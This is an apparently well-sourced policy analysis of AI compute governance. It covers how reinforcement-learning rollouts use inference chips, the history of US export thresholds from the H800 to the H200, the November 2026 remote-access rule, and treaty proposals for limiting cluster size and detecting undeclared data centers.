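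Rollouts can run on the same chips that serve customers. Gao and colleagues' ROSE system keeps two models on each GPU of a service, one answering users and the other generating rollouts when there is room. In their replay of a day's production traffic, the service alone used only 18.9 percent of the GPUs' compute. Using the spare compute for rollouts raised training throughput by 1.3 to 3.3 times over systems with a fixed number of GPUs, while keeping response times within the service's limits. These GPUs don't have to be near the training cluster, because each update leaves over 95 percent of the parameters unchanged and ROSE sends only the changes. This takes less than 20 seconds over an ordinary 20-gigabit link.

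Other systems use the same chips for both roles. In Zarov and colleagues' system, every GPU alternates between inference and training, and both states use a single copy of the parameters, so the system doesn't have to copy them between chips. Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *TIDE* that GPUs in conventional systems of this kind could sit idle for up to 30 percent of the run while waiting for the last rollouts to finish. Their system moves unfinished rollouts onto fewer GPUs and starts training on the others. Identical chips in the same server may therefore be doing different jobs at a given moment and may have swapped jobs a minute later.

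### Whether inference chips limit frontier training

In April 2025, IFP argued that the US had written its export controls when inference played little part in developing frontier models. Now that developers use inference to make synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, chips like the H20 help create frontier models as well as serve them. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the measures that trigger export controls, or restricting data-center chips packaged with high-bandwidth memory that already needs a license when sold separately.

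How much this matters depends partly on what share of a frontier model's compute goes into these stages, and few public figures exist. Ord cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4. If that comparison is in FLOP, then under the table's assumptions, generation accounted for 13 to 38 percent of the model's total FLOP and 36 to 71 percent of its chip time.

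Beam's record is fuller and falls within that range. Pre-training took just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, and reinforcement learning took four weeks on up to about 10,500. The GPUs used for generation alone account for roughly half of the two stages' combined chip time. At the other extreme, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) records 763 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning out of about 53,000, or 1.4 percent. Those figures exclude the inference used for translation, so they may understate inference's share of the work.

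Ord doubted that xAI's spending on reinforcement learning had achieved much, since it did not seem to have greatly improved Grok 4. Reflection more recently had better results with Beam, whose scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning and showed no sign of leveling off. Developers therefore have good reason to keep spending on it.

It is less obvious that a shortage of inference chips would slow them down, because an H800 can generate rollouts too. In *RollArt*'s equal-cost tests, each step took 1.12 to 1.37 times as long when rollouts were generated on H800s alone as when they were generated on a mixture of chip types. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the penalty was at least 1.49 times. These penalties are significant, but a well-funded developer could bear them.

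The comparison assumes that the developer can buy more H800s instead. A Chinese company under export controls may have a fixed stock of them, in which case every H20 used for rollouts frees H800s for updates. Suppose it has 6,000 H800s and needs five chips generating for each one updating, so 1,000 do updates. Adding 6,000 H20s that each generate at 95 percent of an H800's speed would nearly double the rate of training. If each H20 generated at 18 percent of an H800's speed, the rate would rise by 18 percent. In pre-training, the same H20s would add 11 to 15 percent.

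IFP's argument is therefore strongest for training models on long chains of reasoning, the prominent use of reinforcement learning when IFP wrote. It is weaker for training agents, which process a lot of input. In the agent tasks that Gao and colleagues profiled for ROSE, 77 to 86 percent of the tokens were input. Storing and reusing earlier calculations removes much of the work of processing that input, but even with reuse, for much of its run Beam processed more new input tokens than it generated.

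A chip shortage would also affect training and deployment together, since both can draw on the same chips. In Alibaba's production run, the training GPUs spent up to 62 percent of an iteration waiting for rollouts, and Gao and colleagues estimate that removing the wait would at best cut training time by 22 percent. Adding chips to generate rollouts would recover only part of this, because a few very long rollouts caused some of the delay. A company short of chips could still speed up training by serving fewer customers, or serve more customers by training more slowly.

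### Whether generating rollouts counts as training

Suppose a developer generates all its rollouts on H20s in one country and sends them to H100s in another, which update the model. The H20s run only forward passes, so they do no training if training means computation that changes a model's parameters. But the H100s can't compute the updates without the H20s' rollouts. In Reflection's case, an inspector who counted only the chips doing updates would miss more than 80 percent of the fleet.

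A rule could instead define training by purpose and include any inference whose outputs are used to update a model. Ord interprets the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act this way. An inspector would then have to find out where a chip's outputs go. Reinforcement learning leaves some evidence, because the chips generating outputs repeatedly receive new parameters and send those outputs back to the training cluster. Generating synthetic data may leave no evidence at the chip, since a model can write text for a customer today and a developer can train on that text next year.

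## Monitoring by chip type

Although a chip's outputs are hard to trace, the chip itself changes little after it leaves the factory, so an exporter can classify it once, before the sale. The United States has regulated AI chip exports this way since October 2022, and chip makers have redesigned their products in response to each set of limits.

### Label, performance and list

"Chip type" can mean what the maker says a chip is for, what its circuits can do, or whether its name is on a list.

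"Inference chip" and "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", a phrase from US export law, are both labels. Anyone can check a label against the maker's brochures, but the maker can change how a chip is labeled by rewriting them.

A regulator can find a chip's performance on its datasheet or have a laboratory measure it, and the performance is the same whoever buys the chip.

A list that names specific products makes it clear that those chips are covered, but a new model is not covered until someone adds it. The US government came close to using a list in April 2025, when it told Nvidia that one named chip, the H20, needed an export license.

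US rules draw on all three, and rely mostly on performance.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines two measures for a single chip. One is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over the chip's processing units

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Chip makers count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. Datasheets usually include the doubling, so TPP is the advertised rate times the bit length. A chip that handles several bit lengths is rated by its highest TPP, and the extra speed from sparsity doesn't count.

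- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- H20: 148 × 16 = 2,368

The 8-bit rates give nearly the same scores, because these chips run twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. So a maker can't lower a chip's score by advertising a different number format.

The other measure relates this score to the amount of silicon:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area in mm²

A die is a single piece of silicon with circuits on it. The area used to calculate performance density includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced factories make, so it excludes the memory packaged with a GPU. The H100's die measures 814 mm², which gives a density of 19.4. The H20 uses the same die with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled, so its density is 2.9.

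Neither formula includes memory capacity, memory bandwidth or links. Nvidia's successive designs for China differ from its other chips mainly in which of these properties they keep:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth | Links within a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
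| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |

### The 2022 rule and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security began the controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), out of concern that advanced chips would help China modernize its military and develop weapons of mass destruction. Exporting a chip to China required a license if the chip reached both of two limits. The first was a score of 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP. The second was a total rate of 600 GB/s for data moving between the chip and other chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The A100 was just over the first limit and exactly at the second.

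The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a maker could avoid it by getting below one. Nvidia slowed the links between chips and kept the arithmetic rate the same, which produced the A800 and then the H800. According to IFP, Chinese companies could buy the H800, which had the H100's full arithmetic rate, for nearly seven months before the US blocked it. IFP also reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s.

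### The 2023 rule and the H20

The Bureau revised the limits in October 2023, after learning that chips not covered by the 2022 controls could train AI models nearly as well as those that were. The new rule dropped the link-speed test, as National Law Review notes. (The Bureau told one commenter that it was keeping the test, but the legal text of the revised entry does not include it.) A chip was now controlled if its TPP was high enough, or if it had a lower TPP but a high density. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called this a "bright line".

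For exports to China, the rule worked as follows:

| Chip's scores | Designed or marketed for data centers | Other chips |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | License | Notification |
| TPP from 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | License | No requirement |
| TPP from 2,400 to 4,800, density from 1.6 to 5.92 | Notification | No requirement |
| TPP from 1,600 to 2,400, density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification | No requirement |
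| Lower scores | No requirement | No requirement |

The Bureau normally refused the licenses. "Notification" meant that the exporter told the Bureau about the sale in advance, and the Bureau had 25 days to object. "No requirement" applied only to this entry in the control list, 3A090, since another entry or the buyer's identity could still make a license necessary.

The H20 falls narrowly within the bottom row. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have required notification. This time Nvidia had to reduce the chip's arithmetic performance. It kept the fast links, which the rule no longer counted, and gave the chip more memory bandwidth than the H100.

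Staying below the density limit also required Nvidia to waste die area. With a TPP of 2,368, the chip would have reached a density of 3.2 on any die of 740 mm² or smaller. Nvidia used an H100-sized die for 15 percent of an H100's processing performance. At the H100's density, that performance would fit on about 122 mm².

### The H20 and H200 decisions

The US later restricted the H20 without changing any of these limits. By April 2025, Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. IFP argued that the sale was probably illegal even though the chip was below every threshold, because a separate rule forbids supplying chips for supercomputers in China. To keep each site below that rule's limit, the buyers would have had to spread the order over about 500 data centers. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government, citing the supercomputer risk, now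 required a license for the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two.

The decision lasted about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licenses, and in August the government began to grant them under an arrangement to receive 15 percent of the revenue. The hardware did not change between April and August. Measuring a chip determines its legal category, but the government decides how to treat that category.

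The H200 decision went further. According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that the US would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026. The Bureau now reviews an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The Bureau set the TPP limit to fit the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, whereas Nvidia had earlier designed its chips to fit the limits.

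The H200 has more than three times the TPP that required a license in 2023, and it still requires one. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

- The total TPP of the product sent to China may not exceed half the total shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- A US laboratory with no stake in the sale must test samples from each shipment, confirming the TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity.
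- The buyer must screen remote users, and a buyer that rents out the chips may not pass models trained on them to undisclosed users without permission.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the US raised tariffs on semiconductors at the same time, using the same performance thresholds. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, argued in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (January 2026) cites a comment by White House adviser David Sacks that China was "rejecting" the H200.

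Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Those ratios match the gaps between a top chip with a TPP of about 56,000 and the H20 and H200, respectively. The H200 is still a controlled chip, so the second figure applies only if the Bureau approves the licenses.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

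The rules now distinguish three main cases for a single chip going from the United States to China. If the chip is below the 3A090 limits, its TPP and density do not trigger a license requirement. If it reaches those limits but stays below the January 2026 limits, it gets a case-by-case review, provided the exporter meets the conditions. If it is more powerful, the Bureau presumes it will refuse a license. The Bureau also presumes refusal when someone re-exports the chips to China from another country, and when the buyer is a Chinese-owned company outside China.

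In November 2026 the Bureau extended the controls to more countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule restores license requirements for several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned users there. It also limits the total TPP that a data center may offer Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the export rules. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

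Under the 3A090 entry as the Bureau wrote it in 2023, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 can be controlled only if it is "designed or marketed for data centers". A gaming card below that level is exempt whatever its density, while a data-center chip with the same TPP and density may need a license. Above 4,800, the entry covers both types of chip.

The label is also used at chip factories. Since 2025, a factory has had to presume that any advanced chip design from a company without approved status is for a controlled data-center product. The November 2026 rule narrows the ways to overcome that presumption. Designers can no longer rely on their own description of the chip, which makes the label harder to abuse here than in marketing material.

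### The argument against chip-type monitoring

*Whack-a-Chip*, the 2024 paper by Gupta and colleagues on Tencent's use of H20s, gave an early statement of the case against these rules. Their subtitle calls hardware-centric export controls futile. With the evidence on reinforcement learning that has appeared since, the argument has four premises:

- A chip's label does not determine its use.
- Designers will build chips just below any limit.
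- Many weaker chips can replace fewer strong ones.
- Part of training is inference.

The mismatch between a chip's label and its use is an objection only to relying on labels. The other three premises also count against performance limits, though each still allows a different kind of limit.

### A label does not determine use

The labels "training" and "inference" are poor evidence of what a chip can do, because most inference chips can run a training step. The data-center label is somewhat more informative, because Nvidia's gaming cards normally have to send data to each other through the server's main processor, which slows large training jobs.

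Even this difference is partly due to software. Gupta and colleagues report that Nvidia's drivers, rather than the hardware, blocked direct communication on the RTX 4090, a gaming card. In 2024 the startup Tiny Corp. published modified drivers that enabled it. Gupta and colleagues also cite reports of Chinese operators using gaming cards for AI work.

A performance limit avoids the problem. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285 whether it is in a gaming computer or a data center, so it falls under the 2023 controls despite its label. Nvidia responded with a slower version for China, the RTX 4090D.

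Labels are useful as exemptions, because a rule based on performance alone catches products that nobody meant to control. CSET checked more than 900 AI chip products against the 2023 limits, and some of those it flagged were CPUs, the general-purpose processors at the center of ordinary computers. Three Tachyum Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip appeared to need a full license, and 13 Intel Xeon CPUs appeared to need notification. CPU makers had been adding circuits for AI arithmetic. They seldom publish the figure needed to calculate TPP, and whether a CPU falls under the limits can depend on which of its advertised clock speeds the exporter uses.

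The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced an older speed formula that had failed to keep up with computer design. The old formula put cheap, widely available machines in the same category as specially ordered supercomputers. A TPP limit left unchanged for long enough will have a similar effect, so regulators must either raise it or exempt ordinary products, and an exemption usually brings back some kind of label.

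### Designers build just below the limit

Nvidia's A800, H800, H20 and RTX 4090D all support this premise. CSET notes that Intel also made reduced versions of its AI chips for China. Gupta and colleagues expected the cycle to continue because the Chinese market is so valuable to chip makers. They put gaming hardware alone at about $33 billion.

But chips designed to fit a limit can still be much worse than the originals. The H800 kept all of the H100's arithmetic speed, so the 2022 rule did little to slow training on each chip, but the H20 lost 85 percent of that speed. Gupta and colleagues credit the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance, which is far too high for training. Their evidence shows that Tencent could train a capable model on H20s, but not that the limit had no effect on Tencent's training.

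A fixed limit also becomes stricter relative to the best chips as they improve. The H100 has 6.7 times the H20's TPP, and the top chip implied by Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures has 23.6 times the H20's. A company restricted to chips below the 2023 limits would have fallen further behind each year, even if each new chip for China was just under the limits.

Chip designers have kept whatever capabilities a limit did not measure, so the remedy is to measure more of the chip. The memory bandwidth limit that IFP proposed would have to be below 4.0 TB/s to cover the H20, and at or below 3.35 TB/s to cover the H100 by this measure alone. The January 2026 limit of 6.5 TB/s instead determines which controlled chips qualify for lenient treatment, and both the H20 and the H200 are well below it.

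The 50 percent rule also discourages special designs. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its limit under the rule is zero and its maker can't use the case-by-case route. Makers therefore have a reason to sell slightly older American products to China, but not to design a new chip for China just below a TPP of 21,000. They could still design one below the 3A090 limits, where they wouldn't need this route.

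A regulator also needs to know whether a reduction in a chip's performance is permanent. CSET recalls that Intel turned off a set of instructions on its 2021 Alder Lake CPUs, first through updatable code inside the chip and later by physically disabling the circuits. A buyer might be able to reverse the code change. The laboratory tests in the 2026 rule would catch a chip that is faster than its datasheet when it leaves the United States, but not one that the buyer later unlocks.

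### Many weak chips can replace a few strong ones

The Bureau accepted this premise in 2023, when it said that a developer with enough resources could still train large AI systems on chips in the less powerful of its two controlled categories.

A performance density limit partly prevents chip makers from avoiding a TPP limit by dividing one powerful chip into several small ones, each with a low TPP, and selling them together. The small chips would have the same density as the original, so the density limit would still cover them. But the 2023 limits don't apply to data-center chips with a TPP below 1,600, whatever their density, and ten chips just under that level would have slightly more arithmetic capacity than an H100. The maker would have to give each chip its own memory and links, and the buyer would have to keep ten chips working together instead of using one.

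Substituting H20s for 10,000 H100s takes about 67,000 chips. At their rated 400 watts each, the H20s draw 27 megawatts, compared with 7 megawatts for the H100s, before counting cooling and networks. The extra cost and time benefit an exporter trying to delay a rival. IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, rather than money. This statement, from inside the industry the controls were meant to slow, is hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls were futile.

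The same substitution is more serious for a treaty, because a state that wants to break an agreement in secret may be willing to pay four times as much for electricity and wait longer. A limit on each chip does not prevent this if there is no limit on the number of chips. The larger site may be easier to find, but inspectors would then be relying on its size instead of the type of chip.

Counting chips without weighting them is also misleading. IFP described the order for 1.3 million H20s as more than six times the size of Colossus, the largest AI cluster at the time. By TPP, the order was equal to about 195,000 H100s. IFP's ratio implies that Colossus had roughly 200,000 chips, most of them H100s or better, so the order had about the same processing performance as one Colossus. Its total memory bandwidth, which matters for inference, was much larger than that of Colossus.

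### Part of training is inference

A limit that measures only arithmetic can't capture a chip's value for every workload. The H20 has 15 percent of the H800's total processing performance (TPP), but in an equal-cost comparison it generated rollouts at about 95 percent of the H800's speed. TPP therefore underestimated the H20's value for that work about sixfold.

A memory bandwidth limit would catch the H20 and chips like it. It wouldn't settle how to rank them, because the H20 loses much of its advantage when a task has long inputs. The safest design seems to be a rule with separate limits for arithmetic and bandwidth, under which a chip would have to fall below both to be exempt. But that rule would also cover chips that their owners use only to answer customers' questions.

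An exporter may not mind this, since US controls are meant to slow the deployment of advanced AI in China as well as its development. It is a bigger problem for a treaty that restricts training but permits inference, because banning every chip that could generate rollouts would also ban most of the chips that run permitted services.

### What has changed since *Whack-a-Chip*

Later work by Ant Group and ByteDance supports the paper's technical claim that developers can train large models on H20s.

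Gupta and colleagues also predicted that policymakers would be tempted to extend the controls to more chips. The US did so with the H20 in April 2025, then reversed that decision, and later offered China the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast. These reversals are a reason to be cautious about using the American record to test chip limits. The H800 got through because of a flaw in the 2022 rule, whereas the H20 and H200 licenses were political decisions about chips that officials had easily identified.

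The paper recommends that, instead of adopting broader controls, the US identify harmful uses of AI, set benchmarks for them, and train models on restricted hardware to see what a rival could achieve. These steps would help officials decide where to set a limit, but wouldn't show who owns the chips.

### Registering chips instead of restricting them

The four premises are objections to using chip type to separate dangerous chips from harmless ones. A register would only have to record each chip's model, serial number, owner and location, and nobody would have to infer from the model what the chip is doing. The register would still include a chip designed to fall just below an export limit, provided its own threshold was lower than that limit.

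The floor is a practical choice. A TPP of 1,600 would include the H20 and exclude much of consumer electronics. The US control list has a much broader entry for chips with at least 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s of link bandwidth, but a register at that level would include many ordinary devices.

Every other kind of compute monitoring needs this information. Adding up the TPP of the registered chips at a site gives its capacity, which limits the FLOP it can perform in a given time. Checking workloads at declared sites proves little unless inspectors have some assurance that no undeclared chips exist elsewhere.

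IFP propose a way to keep the locations up to date. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which returns a signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server, and the delays from several servers can establish which country the chip is in. IFP say that advanced chips could do this without additional hardware. They suggest easier export terms for chips with the feature, because chip makers profit indirectly from smuggling and otherwise have little reason to add it.

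The method can only locate chips that respond, and any chips that nobody reported will be missing from a register. IFP describes how Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million AI chip dies from TSMC, in violation of US rules. Those dies went into Huawei's Ascend chips, so an American register of Nvidia's exports would have missed them. A register that tracked dies from the factory onward could have included them, but only if TSMC had known who the real customer was.

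## Monitoring by total computing capacity

An inspector applies a capacity threshold by adding up the performance of all the chips that can work together and comparing the total with the limit. The total includes both chips sold for training and chips sold for inference. Replacing a few strong chips with many weak ones doesn't help an operator stay below the limit, because the weak ones count too.

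With total processing performance (TPP) as the unit, the calculation is:

aggregate TPP = (number of chips × TPP per chip), added up over all types of chip

Yan and colleagues used a mixed fleet of 24 H800s and 24 H20s for reinforcement learning. Its aggregate TPP was 24 × 15,824 + 24 × 2,368 = 436,608, or 27.6 H100-equivalents. That total stays the same if the H20s switch from generating rollouts to processing customers' queries.

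The sum still undervalues chips that have fast memory but low arithmetic capacity. The H20s supplied only 13 percent of the mixed fleet's TPP, although they did all the generating. The other two fleets in that comparison cost about the same to rent, but the 32 H800s count as 32 H100-equivalents, while the 88 H20s count as only 13. A rule could correct for this by also adding up memory, since the 88 H20s have about 8,400 GB and the 32 H800s have about 2,600 GB.

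### The US rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip could legally rent one in another country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, which filled data centers across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. Rules on shipping chips to China did not cover this because the chips never went there.

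The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows they are for a data center that will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The Bureau decides on applications case by case.

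The limit equals about 758 H100s, or 214 chips with a TPP of 56,000, roughly that of the fastest chips. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s would take 386 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. With 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilization, they would take 193 days.

Morrison Foerster points out that the rule also covers later changes in use. If a data center buys chips for other customers and later gives Chinese companies access above the limit, it then needs a license, even if its present owner had no part in the original sale. The Bureau's usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content does not apply. Data centers that were already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue.

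The only exception based on use is for commercial recommender systems. The exemption for American-owned companies applies to a different part of the rule, the license requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, and it depends on monthly reports, as Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. An American cloud company could therefore send chips to its own data center in Malaysia without a license, but would need one to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese customers.

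The rule also depends on chip type, because it applies only to chips that reach the limits in the 3A090 entry and to computers containing them. The H20 is just below those limits. About 5,070 H20s would exceed 12 million TPP, but a data center with only H20s would appear to be outside the new control regardless of how many it had.

Earlier American rules set different thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI, or about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted shipments totaling up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or 1,700 H100s.

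### A treaty limit of 16 H100-equivalents

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much lower limit in their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction on the present course. The treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The American rule's limit is 47 times higher. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

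The limit is meant to support the treaty's rules on training, under which a run above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring and a run above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Suppose someone trains a model on exactly 16 H100s, using 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilization:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

- 10²² FLOP takes 7.3 days
- 10²⁴ FLOP takes 731 days, or two years

An unmonitored cluster could pass the lower training limit in about a week. The higher limit is much better protected, because the cluster would have to run for two years to pass it, while better-funded developers elsewhere were under inspection. Extending the time needed to pass the lower limit to a month would require lowering the monitoring threshold to four H100s, so even a single standard H100 server, which has eight, would have to be monitored.

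If the treaty counted every kind of chip, even a limit of 16 would affect people who have nothing to do with AI. Forty-eight of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards exceed that limit, and a large internet café or an animation studio might have that many. Counting every chip would spare inspectors from deciding what an AI chip is, but many more owners would have to declare their equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs and CPUs out of their analysis and say more research is needed on whether such chips could be used to break an agreement.

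### Speed limits in other treaty proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten also compare the limits in other proposals. *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would each require a license above one processing speed and prohibit anything above a higher one. A third proposal, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP but has no speed limit.

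The table converts each limit to an equivalent number of H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and shows how much computation a cluster exactly at the limit could perform in a year at 40 percent utilization.

| Rule or proposal | Speed limit (FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | Above the limit | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 | Monitored facilities only | 2.0 × 10²³ |
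| *A Narrow Path*, lower | 10¹⁷ | 101 | License | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| US rule, November 2026 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 758 | Export license | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
| *Keep the Future Human*, lower | 10¹⁸ | 1,010 | License | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| *A Narrow Path*, upper | 10¹⁹ | 10,100 | Ban | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| *Keep the Future Human*, upper | 10²⁰ | 101,000 | Ban | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

A treaty that sets its limit in FLOP/s must also specify a number format, because a chip's FLOP/s depends on the format. In 8-bit arithmetic, it takes only 51 H100s to reach 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A limit in TPP avoids this problem.

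*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal set the same limits on training compute, with a license required above 10²⁵ FLOP and a ban above 10²⁷, but the speed limits in *A Narrow Path* are ten times lower. Under Aguirre's proposal, a cluster just below either speed limit would reach the matching FLOP limit in 289 days. A patient developer could wait that long, so inspectors would still have to count the FLOP in each training run. Under *A Narrow Path*, it would take 7.9 years, which developers are unlikely to wait, so a regulator who enforced the speed limits well would have much less need to count FLOP.

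### Which chips count as one cluster

To measure total computing capacity, an inspector first has to decide which chips to count together. The 2023 executive order counted machines together only if they were in a single data center and connected at more than 100 gigabits per second. The November 2026 rule instead adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

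The older test works well for pre-training, in which chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, but poorly for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues' ROSE system sends updated parameters over a 20-gigabit link to distant chips that generate rollouts. That link is slow enough that the executive order would not have counted these chips, which can be most of the fleet, as part of the same cluster as the chips updating the model.

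Developers can also spread pre-training over several sites with methods that need less communication, such as Ant Group's. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such low-bandwidth training to make any given threshold harder to enforce over time.

The newer definition covers sites connected by ordinary networks, but it relies more on judgment, because a large cloud company connects nearly all of its data centers and may or may not run them "as a unified whole". Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they rent to Chinese customers from the rest, and that they send the Bureau comments on how it adds up the total. Neither definition covers generating synthetic data at one site and training on it at another, since the two sites need no connection.

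An operator can also stay just below the limit. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated companies. It has access to 7,000 H100s, but no single data center exceeds 12 million TPP. The sites would probably count as linked if the developer connected them for one large training run, but it could instead use each one for separate experiments or for generating training data. If one data center rents 100 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies, the Bureau's preamble doesn't make clear whether the ten rentals should be added together, because it sometimes describes the customer as "an entity" and sometimes as "companies".

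Adding up each customer's capacity across all suppliers would deal with the first case, but suppliers would have to tell a regulator who their customers are and how much each one rents. A lower limit also makes splitting less practical. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, someone would need 625 separate sites to run the equivalent of 10,000 H100s without monitoring.

### Finding undeclared sites

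The American rule relies on suppliers and data centers to investigate their customers. A treaty also has to deal with undeclared sites, which are harder to find the smaller they are. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how a facility's visible features change with its size. The last column of this table adds the time each facility would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for Scher and colleagues' ban, using 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilization.

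| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Units like ordinary commercial air conditioning | 293 days |

The largest of these would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and the smallest in a 12-meter shipping container. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a 2,000-square-meter building looks odd in a satellite image. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test and missed all the smaller ones, but the test included only four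 of those smaller data centers.

Electricity records have similar limits. A data center draws a large, steady load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But at 10 MW, inspectors would have to rule out smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines and at least several hundred ordinary data centers. At 0.1 MW, a data center's load resembles that of millions of other commercial customers.

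Tracing who owns the chips works better than looking for buildings, but knowing the owner doesn't always reveal where the chips are. Epoch AI could name the owners of most of the world's frontier AI chips, yet the facilities it has identified house only 15 percent of them. It searched only for very large sites, so a thorough search would find more.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, but they think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out. They caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

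Even so, the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues want is far below what satellites can find. Sixteen H100s draw about 16 kilowatts, and satellites could reliably find a site only if it were about 600 times larger. A site that size could complete a prohibited training run in three days. Physical searches therefore can't enforce the limit. Scher and colleagues would combine them with supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

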